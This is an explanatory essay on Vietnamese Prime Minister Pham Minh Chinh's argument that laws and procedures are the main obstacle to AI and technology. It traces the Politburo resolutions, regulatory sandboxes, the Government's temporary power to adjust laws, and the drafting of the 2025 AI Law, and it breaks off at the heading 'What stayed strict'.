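# Pham Minh Chinh on legal institutions as the main obstacle to AI and technology in Vietnam

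## The claim that law is the main obstacle, and where it came from

Pham Minh Chinh was Prime Minister of Vietnam from 5 April 2021 to 7 April 2026. Before that, he rose to lieutenant general in the Ministry of Public Security, ran Quang Ninh province as its Communist Party secretary from 2011 to 2015, and then headed the Party commission that handles senior appointments. He holds a doctorate in law. As prime minister he argued that Vietnam's laws and procedures were the main obstacle to its development, and he applied this to artificial intelligence and semiconductors as well as to housing and roads. He often called institutions the "bottleneck of bottlenecks", a phrase the Party leadership also used.

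A Vietnamese prime minister cannot change the law alone. The Politburo, the Party's small leading body, sets the direction in resolutions that bind Party members, who include nearly everyone who drafts or votes on bills. The Government, headed by the prime minister, turns that direction into bills, with individual ministries doing most of the drafting. The National Assembly, the legislature, debates and passes the bills. The Government then issues decrees, and ministries issue circulars, with the details officials need before they can apply a law. As a Politburo member, Chinh had a say in that direction, but late in his term he ranked third in the Party, behind General Secretary To Lam (Tô Lâm) and the state president.

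The Vietnamese word translated as "institutions", *thể chế*, refers to the laws, procedures and state arrangements that govern an activity, not to organisations such as universities or ministries. Trịnh (2025), in *Vấn đề pháp luật và “điểm nghẽn” cần tháo gỡ vì sự*, defines an institutional bottleneck as a barrier, gap or inconsistency in the laws and rules of state management that hinders development or weakens the state's capacity to govern. The article's examples include slow paperwork and outdated rules, but also bribery, interest groups that steer policy, and agencies that fail to coordinate. This breadth makes the claim hard to judge, because if "institutions" covers everything a state does badly, they will almost always look like the main obstacle. Chinh's own speeches mostly concern laws and procedures, so his version is narrower and easier to test.

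### Who said it first

The idea is older than Chinh's premiership. In 2011 the 11th Party Congress named institutions, infrastructure and human resources as three "strategic breakthroughs", the Party's term for its reform priorities, and later congresses kept institutional reform among them. According to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Efficiency of three strategic breakthroughs promoted*, Chinh said in November 2025 that the list dated from that congress and remained highly relevant.

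Chinh took up the institutional part of the claim early, when he chaired a national conference on institution building on 16 September 2021. Lang Giang District's *PM orders to pay high attention to institution building, completing* gives no year, but his remarks on Covid-19 testing and participants' proposals for law-making in the 2021–2026 term place the event in 2021. He told ministries and provinces that investing in institution building was investing in development. He complained that some ministries left the work to vice ministers or even department heads, and he asked for a pilot framework for new technologies and business models. He also called human resources "the decisive factor" among the country's resources, which fits poorly with the ranking he adopted later.

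By then others were using similar language. The economist Nguyen Dinh Cung, a former director of the Central Institute for Economic Management, a state think tank, spoke of institutional bottlenecks on private firms in Vietstock's *Businesses hindered by institutional bottlenecks* (2022). The doubled phrase came two years later, and dated reports give this order:

- On 20 September 2024 To Lam closed a meeting of the Party's Central Committee. Tô Lâm's *Phát biểu bế mạc Hội nghị Trung ương 10 khóa XIII* (2024) records agreement on a stronger breakthrough in institutions and on removing bottlenecks, but does not contain the phrase.
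- On 28 September Chinh told a committee reviewing faulty laws to find and remove institutional "bottlenecks", as Báo Hải Dương's *Law making must have breakthrough thinking and long-term vision* (2024) records.
- On 20 October Tô Lâm's speech to a national Party conference repeated the call, again without the phrase.
- On 21 October To Lam told the National Assembly that, of the three largest bottlenecks, institutions were the "bottleneck of bottlenecks". Trịnh quotes the sentence.
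- On 4 December Chinh called institutional reform the "breakthrough of breakthroughs", in VietNamNet's *Prime Minister calls institutional reform the breakthrough of breakthroughs* (2024).
- On 25 December Chinh said that institutions were still "the bottleneck of bottlenecks", as reported by Thu Giang, in *Institutions are still the bottleneck of bottlenecks*.

To Lam used the phrase about nine weeks before Chinh. An earlier use by Chinh could still turn up, but people who discussed the phrase at the time also credited it to To Lam, the Party chief. A later VietNamNet article credits both leaders with introducing it in late 2024, which is roughly the right time, but does not make clear that To Lam used it first. Chinh adopted To Lam's wording for a concern he had been pressing since his first months in office.

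### The argument

The first step in the argument is that institutions constrain infrastructure and skills. Chinh tended to assert this, and others explained it. Trịnh calls institutions the root cause. He argues that where rules overlap or lag behind events, a country wastes its resources even if it has good infrastructure and plenty of skilled people. Hoang Minh Hieu, a National Assembly deputy, similarly told VietNamNet that institutions are the foundation on which the other two operate. A good deal of evidence supports the claim about infrastructure. The VietNamNet article on the phrase reports 2,200 stalled projects, worth about $235 billion and covering more than 300,000 hectares, and attributes the delays to tangled law.

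The skills half of the argument is weaker, because scarce skills also contribute to bad law. Trịnh attributes the persistence of institutional bottlenecks mainly to the limited ability of the officials and agencies that write the laws, so ranking one bottleneck above the others starts to look circular.

Chinh also argued that the state can fix institutional problems because it created them. On 23 May 2025, according to VOV World (2025), he told National Assembly deputies, "Since institutions are created by us, we must resolve institutional bottlenecks ourselves". A month earlier, in VOV World's *Institutional reform is key to unlocking Vietnam’s growth* (2025), he had called institutional constraints the biggest hurdle but also the most solvable one. These are separate claims. A legislature can amend a statute in one session, while a power grid takes years and a great deal of money, so even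 someone who doubted that law was the largest obstacle might agree to start there.

The last step is that good institutions become a competitive edge. If a firm can get a permit or test a product faster in Vietnam than in a neighbouring country, the law itself attracts investment. For Chinh, this required the people who write rules to change their attitude. VOV World reports that at a meeting of the same law-review committee, some time between September 2024 and September 2025, he called on them to abandon the mindset of "if you can't manage it, ban it". He also criticised officials who manage things they do not understand. The "ban it" line did not originate with Chinh either, since To Lam had attacked the same habit in the speech of 21 October 2024.

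In September 2025 Chinh told the committee that 834 of 2,092 recommendations about legal problems, nearly 40%, had proved well-founded, according to Đại biểu Nhân dân's *Removing legal bottlenecks must not be delayed* (2025). Officials agreed that another 1,237 did not concern legal bottlenecks. State bodies have a reason to defend their own rules, so the true share of well-founded recommendations may be higher. Still, the figures suggest that many people who think a law is blocking them are blocked by something else, such as an official's reading of it.

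Economists also disagree about whether weak institutions hold back growth in general. The World Bank warned in 2021 that Vietnam would fall into a "middle income institutional trap" unless it improved its economic institutions. *Institutional Bottlenecks and Viet Nam’s Prospects for Growth and Development* (2023), a policy brief from the United Nations Development Programme, reports that rich countries tend to have better institutions, but that the evidence shows no consistent relationship between institutional quality and growth. It also warns against generalising from imported models of governance. This weakens the broader claim that fixing institutions will reliably produce growth everywhere else, though it does not refute the complaint that a particular Vietnamese law blocks a particular project.

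### What the Politburo resolved

The Communist Party of Vietnam's Resolution 57 of 22 December 2024, *Nghị quyết của Bộ Chính trị về đột phá phát triển* (2024), covers science, technology, innovation and digital transformation. It names institutions, people, infrastructure, data and strategic technologies as the core concerns, and makes institutions the prerequisite, to be improved before the rest. It rejects the "ban it" mindset in nearly the words Chinh used. It also allows pilots for new problems, lets firms test new technology under supervision, and calls for shielding those who run such tests from liability for economic losses from causes outside their control. Chinh's first dated use of "bottleneck of bottlenecks" came three days later.

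The resolution does more than call for fewer rules, since it also describes cybersecurity and data security as inseparable from the whole programme. Its opening diagnosis lists weak institutions alongside a shortage of highly skilled people and poor digital infrastructure, so the priority given to institutions is a decision about what to fix first. The text includes no measurement showing that weak institutions do the most damage.

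Resolution 66 of 30 April 2025, the Communist Party of Vietnam's *Nghị quyết của Bộ Chính trị về đổi mới công tác* (2025), focuses on law-making, which it calls the "breakthrough of breakthroughs" in improving institutions. It aims to make law a competitive advantage, with an investment climate among the top three in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations by 2028. It sets 2025 as the deadline for largely clearing legal bottlenecks, and it names AI among the new fields that need a legal framework.

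Resolution 66 says that most laws should set only principles and leave matters that may change to the Government, ministries and localities. Laws on human rights, citizens' rights and court procedure still need to be specific. Chinh had told ministries to draft this kind of framework law on 4 December 2024, almost five months before the Politburo's resolution. Trịnh, who is also in the reform camp, lists avoiding "framework laws" among the remedies, because laws should state clearly who may do what.

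The resolution also puts the General Secretary in charge, through a new central steering committee on institutions and law that includes representatives of the Government and the National Assembly. It directs the Government's Party committee to have the Ministry of Justice draft a measure for the Assembly's next session. It also acknowledges that enforcement remains weak and good legal drafters are scarce, two problems the slogan tends to hide. Drafters are so scarce that the Politburo offers some of them a monthly supplement equal to their full basic salary.

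### The claim applied to AI

On 14 March 2025 Chinh made this argument at a policy forum in Hanoi on semiconductors and AI. The forum was part of a conference of more than 1,000 participants that Vietnam's National Innovation Centre organised with Aitomatic, an American AI company. In VietnamPlus' *PM urges global partners to support Vietnam's AI, semiconductor development* (2025), Chinh calls institutions both the "bottleneck of bottlenecks" and the "breakthrough of breakthroughs" for these industries. He said the Government would cut at least 30% of cumbersome administrative procedures and hand more decisions to lower levels. It would also build transport, digital and energy infrastructure, and train 100,000 engineers for AI and semiconductors in the coming years.

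The reported speech did not identify a law that was holding back an AI developer. The 30% target covered administrative procedures in general, so cutting a construction permit would count towards it as much as easing chip imports. Much of what Chinh asked of foreign partners was also unrelated to legal reform: cheap loans, technology transfer through research centres, and management posts for Vietnamese staff in global companies.

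Phạm's *Vietnam is actively training 100,000 semiconductor and AI engineers* briefly mentions AI's harms. It reports that Chinh wanted every citizen to have a virtual assistant, and said the country should protect people's security and safety and limit AI's negative side while developing it. The report names no specific harm or rule to prevent one.

According to the same report, Chinh called the supply of skilled people the biggest challenge. A month later, he called institutional constraints the biggest hurdle. Taken literally, the two statements conflict. But the first is a rough English translation, so "biggest" may be stronger than what he said. The statements are also compatible if they mean that law is the obstacle to tackle first, because the state can change it quickly, and that skills will take longest to address. The skills problem is also partly legal. Resolution 57 proposes special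 terms on nationality, housing and income to attract leading scientists from abroad.

But that reading abandons part of the slogan's claim. Amending laws cannot shorten the years it takes to educate an engineer, or quickly supply the lecturers to teach 100,000 of them. For AI, the forum supports "institutions first" as the order in which to do the work, but gives little support to the idea that institutions are what holds skills back.

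### Why reform since 2011 had disappointed

In *New mindset key to resolving institutional bottlenecks, promote growth*, Dinh and Minh Hue (2024) asked Nguyen Dinh Cung, a month after To Lam's speech, why institutions were still the worst bottleneck in 2024 when they had been a declared priority since 2011. He agreed with the Party chief's phrase and mainly blamed a mindset of control. Laws set up thousands of checkpoints, he said, and by the time an investor has passed them, the opportunity may be gone. He added that laws contradict one another, so firms face conflicting requirements.

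Cung describes two further problems that have more to do with how the state behaves. When a manager breaks the law, the authorities freeze the company's project as evidence, and it can sit idle for years. Cung compares this to impounding a vehicle because of what the driver did. He also says that in the previous three or four years officials had begun to seek approval from every conceivable unit before signing anything, because they feared that whatever they did might violate some ministry's rule or a law from ten years ago. He proposes protecting officials who act without personal gain and judging them on results instead of process.

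He was equally critical of attempts to fix the problem. Parliament had passed three laws on land, housing and real estate together, and the property market remained stuck. Lawmakers then tried special resolutions and a law amending several others, which in his view only created more bottlenecks. Later events fit that complaint. The National Assembly revised four investment-related laws in December 2024, and VietNamNet reported that three of them were up for amendment again five months later. The same article cites Ministry of Justice data showing that 32% of legal documents issued over five years needed amending within two years of taking effect.

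Cung's account supports Chinh on the first point, that law obstructs investment and that the urge to control is a large part of why. It supports him much less on the second. Chinh reasoned that the state could remove the obstacles because it had created them. Cung thought reform would hardly succeed if it relied only on the administrative apparatus that had written the bad laws, and in Nguyen Dinh Cung (2024), a commentary on To Lam's speech, he criticised drafting behind closed doors. He wanted a team of outside experts and business people, under a leader willing to take personal responsibility, and he wanted some laws abolished outright. (He also thought that this could clear the property and infrastructure bottlenecks within a week, which is hard to credit.)

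Survey evidence supports his emphasis on officials. VietNamNet's *Vietnam's need for legislative innovation to foster economic growth* reports that the share of firms saying provincial departments did not follow their own leaders' policies rose from about 32% in 2021 to 45% in 2022. A better law would not by itself make those departments follow the policies.

Cung's examples come from land, construction and property, which have many old laws. AI had almost no law of its own in 2024, so his argument applies to it only in part, through the general rules on investment, procurement and research funding that technology firms also have to follow. He and Chinh disagreed most about the volume of legislation. In April 2025 Chinh looked forward to a National Assembly session that would pass a record number of laws and resolutions. Cung had by then stopped commenting on draft laws because he believed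 that the way Vietnam made them was adding to the problem.

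## Pilot rules and sandboxes for new technology in 2025

In 2025 Vietnam adopted laws, resolutions and decrees meant to stop old rules from holding up new products. Several leave the old rules in place but create exceptions, either for a trial period or for a single firm. One such exception is the regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tests a product on real customers, under supervision and for a limited time, even though the law does not yet cover the product or would normally forbid it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority launched the first sandbox in 2016, for financial technology.

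The ride-hailing company Grab began operating in Vietnam in 2014 and spent its early years there in a legal grey area. According to Nhan Dan's *Accelerating Sandbox Mechanism in Vietnam*, policymakers responded slowly and hesitantly, which left the market without effective oversight and led to unfair competition between Grab and taxi firms.

But Grab entered the market despite the lack of rules, and so did peer-to-peer lending apps, which match private lenders with borrowers. Nguyen Quang Dong, who directs the Institute for Policy Studies and Media Development, told Nhan Dan that the lending apps were multiplying and that rampant fraud was harming consumers. He added that the lack of a sandbox hurts law-abiding firms. So the gap in the law mostly held back cautious companies, while bolder ones went ahead unsupervised. That is a good reason to have sandboxes, but it differs from Chinh's complaint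 that the law stops things from happening.

The Government ran trials before 2025, but VietNamNet counts only two in 2016–2021. One let technology firms connect passengers with contract cars through an app, and the other let telecoms companies offer payments from phone accounts. Dau Anh Tuan, head of the legal department at the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry (VCCI), did not consider them true sandboxes. Each covered one narrow type of service, there was no clear procedure for starting another, and participants were not exempt from existing law.

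### Resolution 193 and the case for "special" rules

On 7 February 2025 the Government Office passed on an instruction from Chinh to review obstacles and propose preferential rules for carrying out the Politburo's Resolution 57. The Ministry of Science and Technology (Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ) cited that instruction in its formal request to the Government, *Đề nghị xây dựng Nghị quyết của Quốc hội về thí điểm* (2025). On 15 February a minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, presented the draft to the National Assembly on Chinh's authority, VnExpress reported. The Assembly passed it as Resolution 193/2025/QH15 on 19 February.

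Chinh argued for the draft in a group discussion on 15 February. According to Nam Anh (2025), in *PM pushes for “special mechanisms” to drive science & tech advancement*, he wanted "special" mechanisms and not just "specific" ones, and he listed five:

- **Infrastructure.** Vietnam's was weak, so the state should draw in private money through public-private partnerships.
- **Management.** Private operators could run publicly funded facilities, and the public could use privately funded ones.
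- **Commercialisation.** Scientists should be able to bring their work to market with fewer procedures and without having to ask officials for favours.
- **Liability.** People who draft policy need protection if it goes wrong. Chinh noted that those who carry it out had no such protection.
- **People.** Taxes, housing, visas and labour contracts should help to attract talent, including foreigners.

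Much of this list is about using law to get money and people, and the resolution is similar. The official consolidated text, *Về thí điểm một số cơ chế, chính sách đặc biệt* (2025) by Quốc hội (the National Assembly), offers telecoms companies 15% of the average equipment cost of each 5G station if they put at least 20,000 into use by the end of 2025. It lets ministries and provinces award many digital contracts without competitive tender in 2025 and 2026. A Vietnamese firm that builds the country's first small chip plant can recover 30% of the investment, up to 10 trillion dong (about $380 million), and receive land without an auction.

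The prime minister decides some of the largest exceptions himself. He chooses the firm that will build the chip plant, authorises trials of low-orbit satellite internet, and limits how many subscribers the trials can have. Foreign investors may own any share of the operator in these trials. Each trial can last up to five years, and all must end before 2031.

Resolution 193 also originally excused institutions from repaying public money when a research project missed its goals, provided they had followed the required procedures. The Assembly put this principle into the permanent STI Law in June and repealed the resolution's research provisions from 1 October. The pilot rules had been in place for only four months when the law passed, which is hardly long enough for a research project to start and fail, so the legislature had little chance to see how they worked.

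The resolution only partly met Chinh's request on liability. Its general clause offers relief to officials who help draft and issue the special policies, but does not mention those who carry them out, the group he had said was unprotected. The STI Law later filled much of that gap.

### A faster way to make laws

The Assembly also passed a new law on law-making on 19 February, with 459 of the 461 deputies present in favour, according to VietnamPlus' *National Assembly adopts two revised laws*. It took effect on 1 April. Previously, officials had to work out and assess the policy behind a law before drafting the text. Viet Law's *Vietnam Law on Promulgating Legal Documents 2025* explains that the new law keeps both stages for new and replacement laws, for amendments that restrict constitutional rights, and for the Assembly's own pilot resolutions. Other amendments go straight to drafting.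 The firm estimates that this could cut the time needed from 22 months to 12.

The saving therefore comes mostly from amending existing laws. A country that wants its first AI statute still has to go through both stages.

The National Assembly's *Law on Promulgation of Legal Documents* (2025) also sets limits on pilots. Every pilot needs a fixed period and a review, after which the state decides whether to continue it or write permanent rules. The Assembly may pilot policies that conflict with existing laws, but the Government may pilot only matters within its own powers that no law yet regulates, or policies that depart from its own decrees and resolutions. Generally, only the body that issued a legal document may amend it, but the law lets the Assembly provide otherwise, which it did four months later.

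### How Resolution 206 lets the Government adjust a law

On 24 June 2025, the Assembly adopted Resolution 206/2025/QH15, with 397 of 411 deputies in favour. It allows the Government to issue resolutions that temporarily change provisions of laws, a power the Assembly had never given it before, according to Global Vietnam Lawyers' *Chính phủ được phép “sửa luật” để xử lý những khó khăn* (2025). Although Chinh's Government received the power, the push for it came more from the Party than from Chinh, since the power was meant to help meet the 2025 deadline in the Politburo's Resolution 66.

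Vietnam Law Magazine's *NA approves temporary mechanism to address legal inconsistencies* sets out the grounds for using it, and Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Provisional steps made towards legislative reform*, give the deadlines. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. An agency identifies a faulty provision. It must conflict with another rule, be unclear or impractical, or impose excessive costs or hinder innovation.
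2. The agency drafts a resolution to change it. It may consult the people affected, for at least three working days, but this is optional.
3. The Ministry of Justice checks within five working days that the draft is constitutional, lawful and consistent with other rules.
4. The agency revises the draft and submits it to the Government within another five. The public can read the draft on the National Law Portal.
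5. The Government considers and approves the resolution within five more.
6. The Government reports what it has done to the Assembly and its Standing Committee, the small body that acts between sessions.

The whole procedure can take as few as 18 working days, not counting the time to write the first draft. Tran and Nguyen, both lawyers, estimate that an ordinary amendment takes one to two years.

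The Government cannot use this power to regulate crimes and penalties, court procedure, restrictions on people's rights, the rights and duties that the Constitution reserves for statute, or the basic principles of how the state is organised. Lawyers differ on whether it may change laws that it did not propose. Tran and Nguyen say that it may not, whereas Global Vietnam Lawyers say that it may after consulting the Standing Committee.

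As a further safeguard, according to Global Vietnam Lawyers, the Government must consult the competent Party body before making a change that covers something no law yet regulates, or that would greatly affect the economy, society, defence or security. The legislature receives a report after the change is made.

Resolution 206 expires on 28 February 2027, and any change made under it ends then, or earlier if the Assembly's own amendment takes effect first. A draft from December 2025, *Xử lý khó khăn, vướng mắc trong quy định về trách nhiệm* (2025) by Chính phủ (the Government), is an example of the routine matters involved. It deals with who must build and manage a national database of administrative violations. The Minister of Justice proposed it, although the Ministry of Justice also checks such proposals.

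### The sandbox in the STI Law

Three days after Resolution 206, on 27 June 2025, the Assembly passed the Law on Science, Technology and Innovation, or STI Law. Việt Nam News' *Resolution 68 unleashes innovation potential with first regulatory sandbox* (2025) called the law's testing scheme the country's first regulatory sandbox, although a banking sandbox had already taken effect in July 2025. The STI Law's sandbox is much broader, covering new technologies, processes, products, services and business models in any field when existing law has no rules for them or they depart from those rules. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam’s Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) notes that the Digital Technology Industry Law also relies on this sandbox for testing software and other digital products.

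Under Quốc hội's *Luật Khoa học, công nghệ và đổi mới sáng tạo* (2025), an organisation or enterprise applies to run a test and proposes how long it should last, up to three years. The authorities may extend it once, for up to three more. The Government decides field by field who grants permission, what the conditions are, and how to suspend or end a test, so firms in a field without such rules may have to wait for them.

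Participants in a test must receive a warning about the risks, accurate information about the product and its costs, and a contact for complaints. A firm that followed the rules faces no administrative penalties and does not have to compensate the state for damage, but it must compensate anyone else it harms. The Criminal Code's existing rules on research and testing govern relief from criminal liability. A firm loses its protection if it knew, or had to know, of a danger and failed to report it promptly and take precautions.

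Officials who appraise and license tests get wider protection. If they followed the rules and acted in good faith for the common interest, they owe no civil damages to anyone, including injured members of the public. They too lose this protection if they ignored a danger they knew or were required to know about. The law also protects officials who approve and manage publicly funded research that fails. Given the fear of blame that Cung described, protecting officials may matter as much as protecting firms. People harmed by a properly approved test can claim against the firm, but they may get nothing if it has no money.

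When a test ends, the authorities review the results and decide whether to continue testing or write permanent rules. The law does not guarantee that those rules will be ready in time.

One clause lets the Government, when it writes the detailed sandbox rules for a given field, include provisions that differ from laws passed by the Assembly and report them at the next session. This power resembles the one in Resolution 206, but it applies only to sandboxes and has no expiry date.

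### A credit-scoring tool in the banking sandbox

Banking already had its own scheme under Decree 94, which Chinh's Government issued on 29 April 2025 and which took effect on 1 July. It covers three products: credit scoring, data sharing between banks and other firms, and peer-to-peer lending. The decree, Chính phủ's *Quy định về cơ chế thử nghiệm có kiểm soát* (2025), is specific enough for a reader to follow one product from start to finish.

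Suppose a Vietnamese company builds a system that helps banks make lending decisions by scoring how likely borrowers are to repay. The decree's definition does not depend on the method, so a machine-learning model can qualify. The company must show that current rules give no clear guidance on the product, that the product is innovative and useful, and that it has plans for managing risk and protecting customers. Its chief executive needs a degree in economics, business, law or information technology, and at least two years as a manager in finance or banking.

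To apply, the company sends the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank, a description of the system with a simulation or demonstration, a test plan, a budget and its managers' CVs. A paper application must include two sets of documents and six CDs or USB sticks. The central bank has five working days to check that the file is complete, then 90 working days, more than four months, to assess it with other ministries. The 90 days exclude time the company spends answering questions, which it can do only once.

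If the central bank approves, the company receives a certificate valid for up to two years and must launch within 90 days. It may operate only in Vietnam and within the scope of the certificate. It must report every quarter, file an assessment halfway through, and notify the central bank of any serious incident within 24 hours. Customers must know that the product is on trial and must consent to the use of their data.

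The company also needs approval before it adjusts the product, and approval can take 30 working days or more. This could be a burden for machine-learning models if the central bank treats retraining as an adjustment, because developers may want to retrain a scoring model whenever borrowers' behaviour changes.

The company reports its results at least 90 days before the certificate expires. The central bank can then extend the test, by up to a year at a time and no more than twice, or end it. If it ends the test, the company must stop taking new customers and settle its obligations within six months. The central bank can also grant a certificate of completion, for example when permanent rules for the product have come into force. Joining the sandbox does not guarantee that the company will meet those rules.

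### Government by exception

A system that relies on exceptions gives more power to whoever grants them, which in 2025 was mostly the executive. The Government could adjust statutes under Resolution 206 and depart from them in sandbox rules, while the prime minister chose the recipient of the chip subsidy. Tran and Nguyen welcome Resolution 206 but advise businesses to prepare for rapid regulatory shifts. They also think the resolution may set a precedent for long-term reform, in which case its 2027 expiry date would be less reassuring than it appears.

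According to VietnamPlus' *Legislature adopts several important laws, resolutions on June 25*, the National Assembly amended the new law on law-making on 25 June, four months after passing it, partly to settle which documents remain valid after the redrawing of administrative boundaries. Such rapid changes give a company planning a five-year investment reason to worry, even if each one is sensible.

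Exceptions can also be unfair between firms. Nhan Dan reported that VCCI raised this concern in its comments on the draft Digital Technology Industry Law. If officials approve companies one by one, the first to enter a sandbox may dominate the market before its rivals are allowed to start, and choosing who goes first creates a risk of conflicts of interest. VCCI also objected that requiring a product to be innovative could shut out existing businesses that still lack clear rules. Decree 94 has a similar requirement.

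Delay also does harm, as peer-to-peer lending shows. Nguyen Minh Thao of the Central Institute for Economic Management told Nhan Dan that legal questions about ride-hailing, short-term rentals and online video remained unresolved, which left firms operating at risk and unable to reach their potential. Some legislators wanted the executive to have more freedom. Tran Van Khai, a deputy from Ha Nam province, called the draft law's sandbox too narrow and suggested letting the Government temporarily authorise trials of new technologies. Chinh also told a government committee on science and technology on 17 May that controlled pilots were needed in emerging fields, according to *Vietnamese Gov't pushes for digitalization* (2025).

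Sandboxes are easier to justify than a general power to adjust laws. A sandbox permit covers a named firm and product for a set period, and it gives officials evidence they can use to write better rules. Resolution 206 allows changes to the law for everyone within weeks, with optional consultation and no required trial. The power is limited by an expiry date and excluded subjects, and it makes sense for fixing plain contradictions between statutes, but it is harder to justify for contested choices about new technology, where a legislature's slower debate is useful.

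Permission to make exceptions also does not guarantee speed. In Bizhub's *Accelerating innovation*, the digital transformation expert Nguyễn Đức Dũng blames delays to pilots on complex licensing and poor coordination between ministries, as well as gaps in the law. Decree 94 keeps much of that process, since the central bank still has to consult other ministries on every application. Under the two timetables, the Government could change a provision of a statute in 18 working days, while a company with a credit-scoring tool might wait 90 for permission to test it.

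## How Vietnam wrote its AI law, from late 2024 to December 2025

Sandboxes and pilots help firms operate outside rules that do not suit their products. But Vietnam had few rules specific to AI, so it had to write some. In June 2025 the National Assembly included a chapter on AI in a wider law on the technology industry. In December it passed a separate AI Law, which repealed that chapter.

### The chapter that lasted two months

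The Assembly first discussed the Digital Technology Industry Law in late 2024 and passed it on 14 June 2025. According to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Digital Technology Law* (2025), the law covers AI, semiconductors and digital assets, and aims to promote innovation, support technology firms and make Vietnam more competitive. Its financial and investment incentives started on 1 July 2025. The rest, including the AI chapter, took effect on 1 January 2026.

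By then the Assembly had voted to repeal the chapter. The AI Law, Quốc hội's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), deletes it and four provisions elsewhere in the June law. The AI Law took effect on 1 March 2026, so Vietnam's first statutory rules on AI were formally in force for 59 days.

The June law's AI rules are very unlikely to have changed much in practice. Companies had known since 10 December that those rules would lapse, and any system already running on 1 March had at least another year to meet the new ones. The rest of the June law stayed in force, and AI firms still use its incentives.

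The Assembly repealed the chapter before it took effect, an extreme case of the instability that Cung and others complained about.

### Fifteen weeks from order to vote

The order to draft a separate AI law came in late August 2025, about ten weeks after the June vote. A public draft followed in late September, and consultation ran until 20 October. Nguyen Manh Hung, the Minister of Science and Technology, signed the submission to the Assembly on Chinh's authority. Deputies debated the bill in November and passed it on 10 December.

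The whole process took roughly 15 weeks, whereas one law firm had estimated that simpler amendments would take 12 months under the new law-making rules.

The text also kept changing while people were commenting on it. Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) dates from 6 October, and Quốc hội's revised *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) from 10 October. Both carry the Assembly's name, as bills do, although the Government was responsible for drafting them. In those four days the drafters removed a requirement that high-risk systems in key sectors store and process their data in Vietnam, and a duty on private firms to assess the impact of high-risk systems before selling them.

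Both drafts show signs of hurry. The 6 October draft refers to clause 22 of an article that has only 20 clauses, and directs sandbox applicants to an unrelated article. The 10 October draft still has a bracketed note in place of the list of other laws to amend. It also assigns the national AI ethics framework to the prime minister in one article and to the Government in two others. The consultation had ten days left, so these errors mattered more than they would have in an early draft.

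One reasonable argument for moving fast was that, once the June chapter took effect, firms would have to learn one set of AI rules while waiting for another. The 10 October draft would have avoided this by starting the AI Law on 1 January 2026, the same day as the chapter, so that the older rules never applied. But its bans would not have started until January 2027, and its high-risk duties six months after that. Until then, the binding rules would mainly have been those on labelling, incidents and general-purpose models. One could equally have argued for postponing the chapter and taking longer over its replacement.

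### What a company has to do under the law

Under the final law, a Vietnamese company that sells hospitals a system for reading X-rays, for example, would itself classify the system's risk before anyone uses it. The company considers the system's effect on people's rights and safety, its field of use, and how many people it will reach. A system that could significantly harm life or health is high-risk.

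The company then prepares a file explaining the classification and notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology through a national AI portal. The system next undergoes a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law's requirements. If the prime minister has listed that type of system for compulsory certification, an accredited body must do the check. Otherwise the company may do it itself or hire an accredited body.

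The requirements are fairly general. The company must manage risks, maintain the quality of its training data, keep technical files and logs, and design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene. It must explain to the authorities, in functional terms, what the system is for and how it works, but it does not have to hand over source code or model parameters. The hospital must use the system for its stated purpose and ensure that a person can intervene. After a serious incident, the company must fix, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authorities. A significant change to the system requires a new assessment.

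Medium-risk systems are those that could mislead or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI, such as a chatbot that passes for a person. For these systems, the law mainly requires that users can tell they are talking to a machine, that AI-generated sound, images and video carry a machine-readable mark, and that fakes of real people or events carry a visible label. Everything else is low-risk, and its makers have few duties unless officials suspect a violation.

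### What became looser after October

The final law is much shorter than the October version, but it is not lighter in every respect.

| | Draft of 10 October | Law of 10 December |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 56 | 35 |
| Risk classes | Unacceptable, high, medium, low | High, medium, low |
| Systems the provider must register or notify | High-risk | High-risk and medium-risk |
| Liability insurance for high-risk systems | Compulsory, or an equivalent guarantee | Encouraged |
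| Longest sandbox test | 24 months, plus 12 | Three years, plus three (under the STI Law) |
| Duties start for new high-risk systems | July 2027 | March 2026 |
| Deadline for existing systems | Up to July 2029, if high-risk | March 2027, or September 2027 in health, education and finance |

The largest deletion concerns general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build products on. The October draft would have required their developers to assess risks, publish basic information about what the models can do, and help those companies comply. Models with "systemic risk" (powerful or widespread enough to cause harm across many sectors) would also have needed adversarial testing, which tries to make a model misbehave. Authorities could have banned a non-compliant model from the Vietnamese market.

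None of this is in the final law, which mentions general-purpose models only as something Vietnam should develop. A foreign developer still has duties when it offers a finished system in Vietnam, but none for the model itself. This helps Vietnamese firms that build on others' models, as long as those models work well. If a model has a hidden fault, those firms may have to find it without the technical information the draft would have given them.

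The drafters also abolished the class of "unacceptable" systems and replaced it with a list of prohibited acts. The list still covers serious deception with fake people or events, exploitation of children and other vulnerable groups, and fake content that seriously endangers national security or public order. It no longer names three things that both October drafts would have banned:

- social scoring, where a state body or company rates people and then treats them badly in unrelated settings;
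- large face-recognition databases built by unlawfully collecting images from the internet or surveillance cameras;
- AI used to oppose the Vietnamese state.

The law still bans AI systems intended for acts that other laws forbid. This ban probably covers systems meant for opposing the state and may cover unlawful face databases, since the AI Law separately requires developers to follow data-protection rules. Protection against social scoring is the clearest loss, because a scheme that breaks no other law would now be harder to stop.

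People affected by AI decisions also lost some protection. The October draft would have let them ask for a reasonable explanation of a high-risk system's decision, including what data it used and why it produced that result. The final law entitles them only to public information about how the system works in general, which wouldn't tell someone refused a loan why they were refused.

The final law has lighter requirements for foreign providers than the October draft. The draft would have required any foreign company offering a high-risk system to have a legal entity or agent in Vietnam, and any offering a medium-risk system to have a local representative or contact. Under the final law, foreign providers of high-risk systems must have a contact point, and they need a commercial presence or authorised representative only where certification is compulsory.

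Sandbox participants also gained. Under the October draft, a test could not replace formal certification. The final law lets officials accept test results as a conformity assessment, and reduce or waive a firm's duties based on them. This makes a place in the sandbox much more valuable, and more now depends on how officials judge the results.

Most of these changes favour companies, but companies may not have asked for them. The October structure resembled the European Union's AI Act in having an unacceptable-risk class and special rules for powerful models. A government that wanted a simpler law of its own would have had reason to cut the same clauses.

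### What stayed strict

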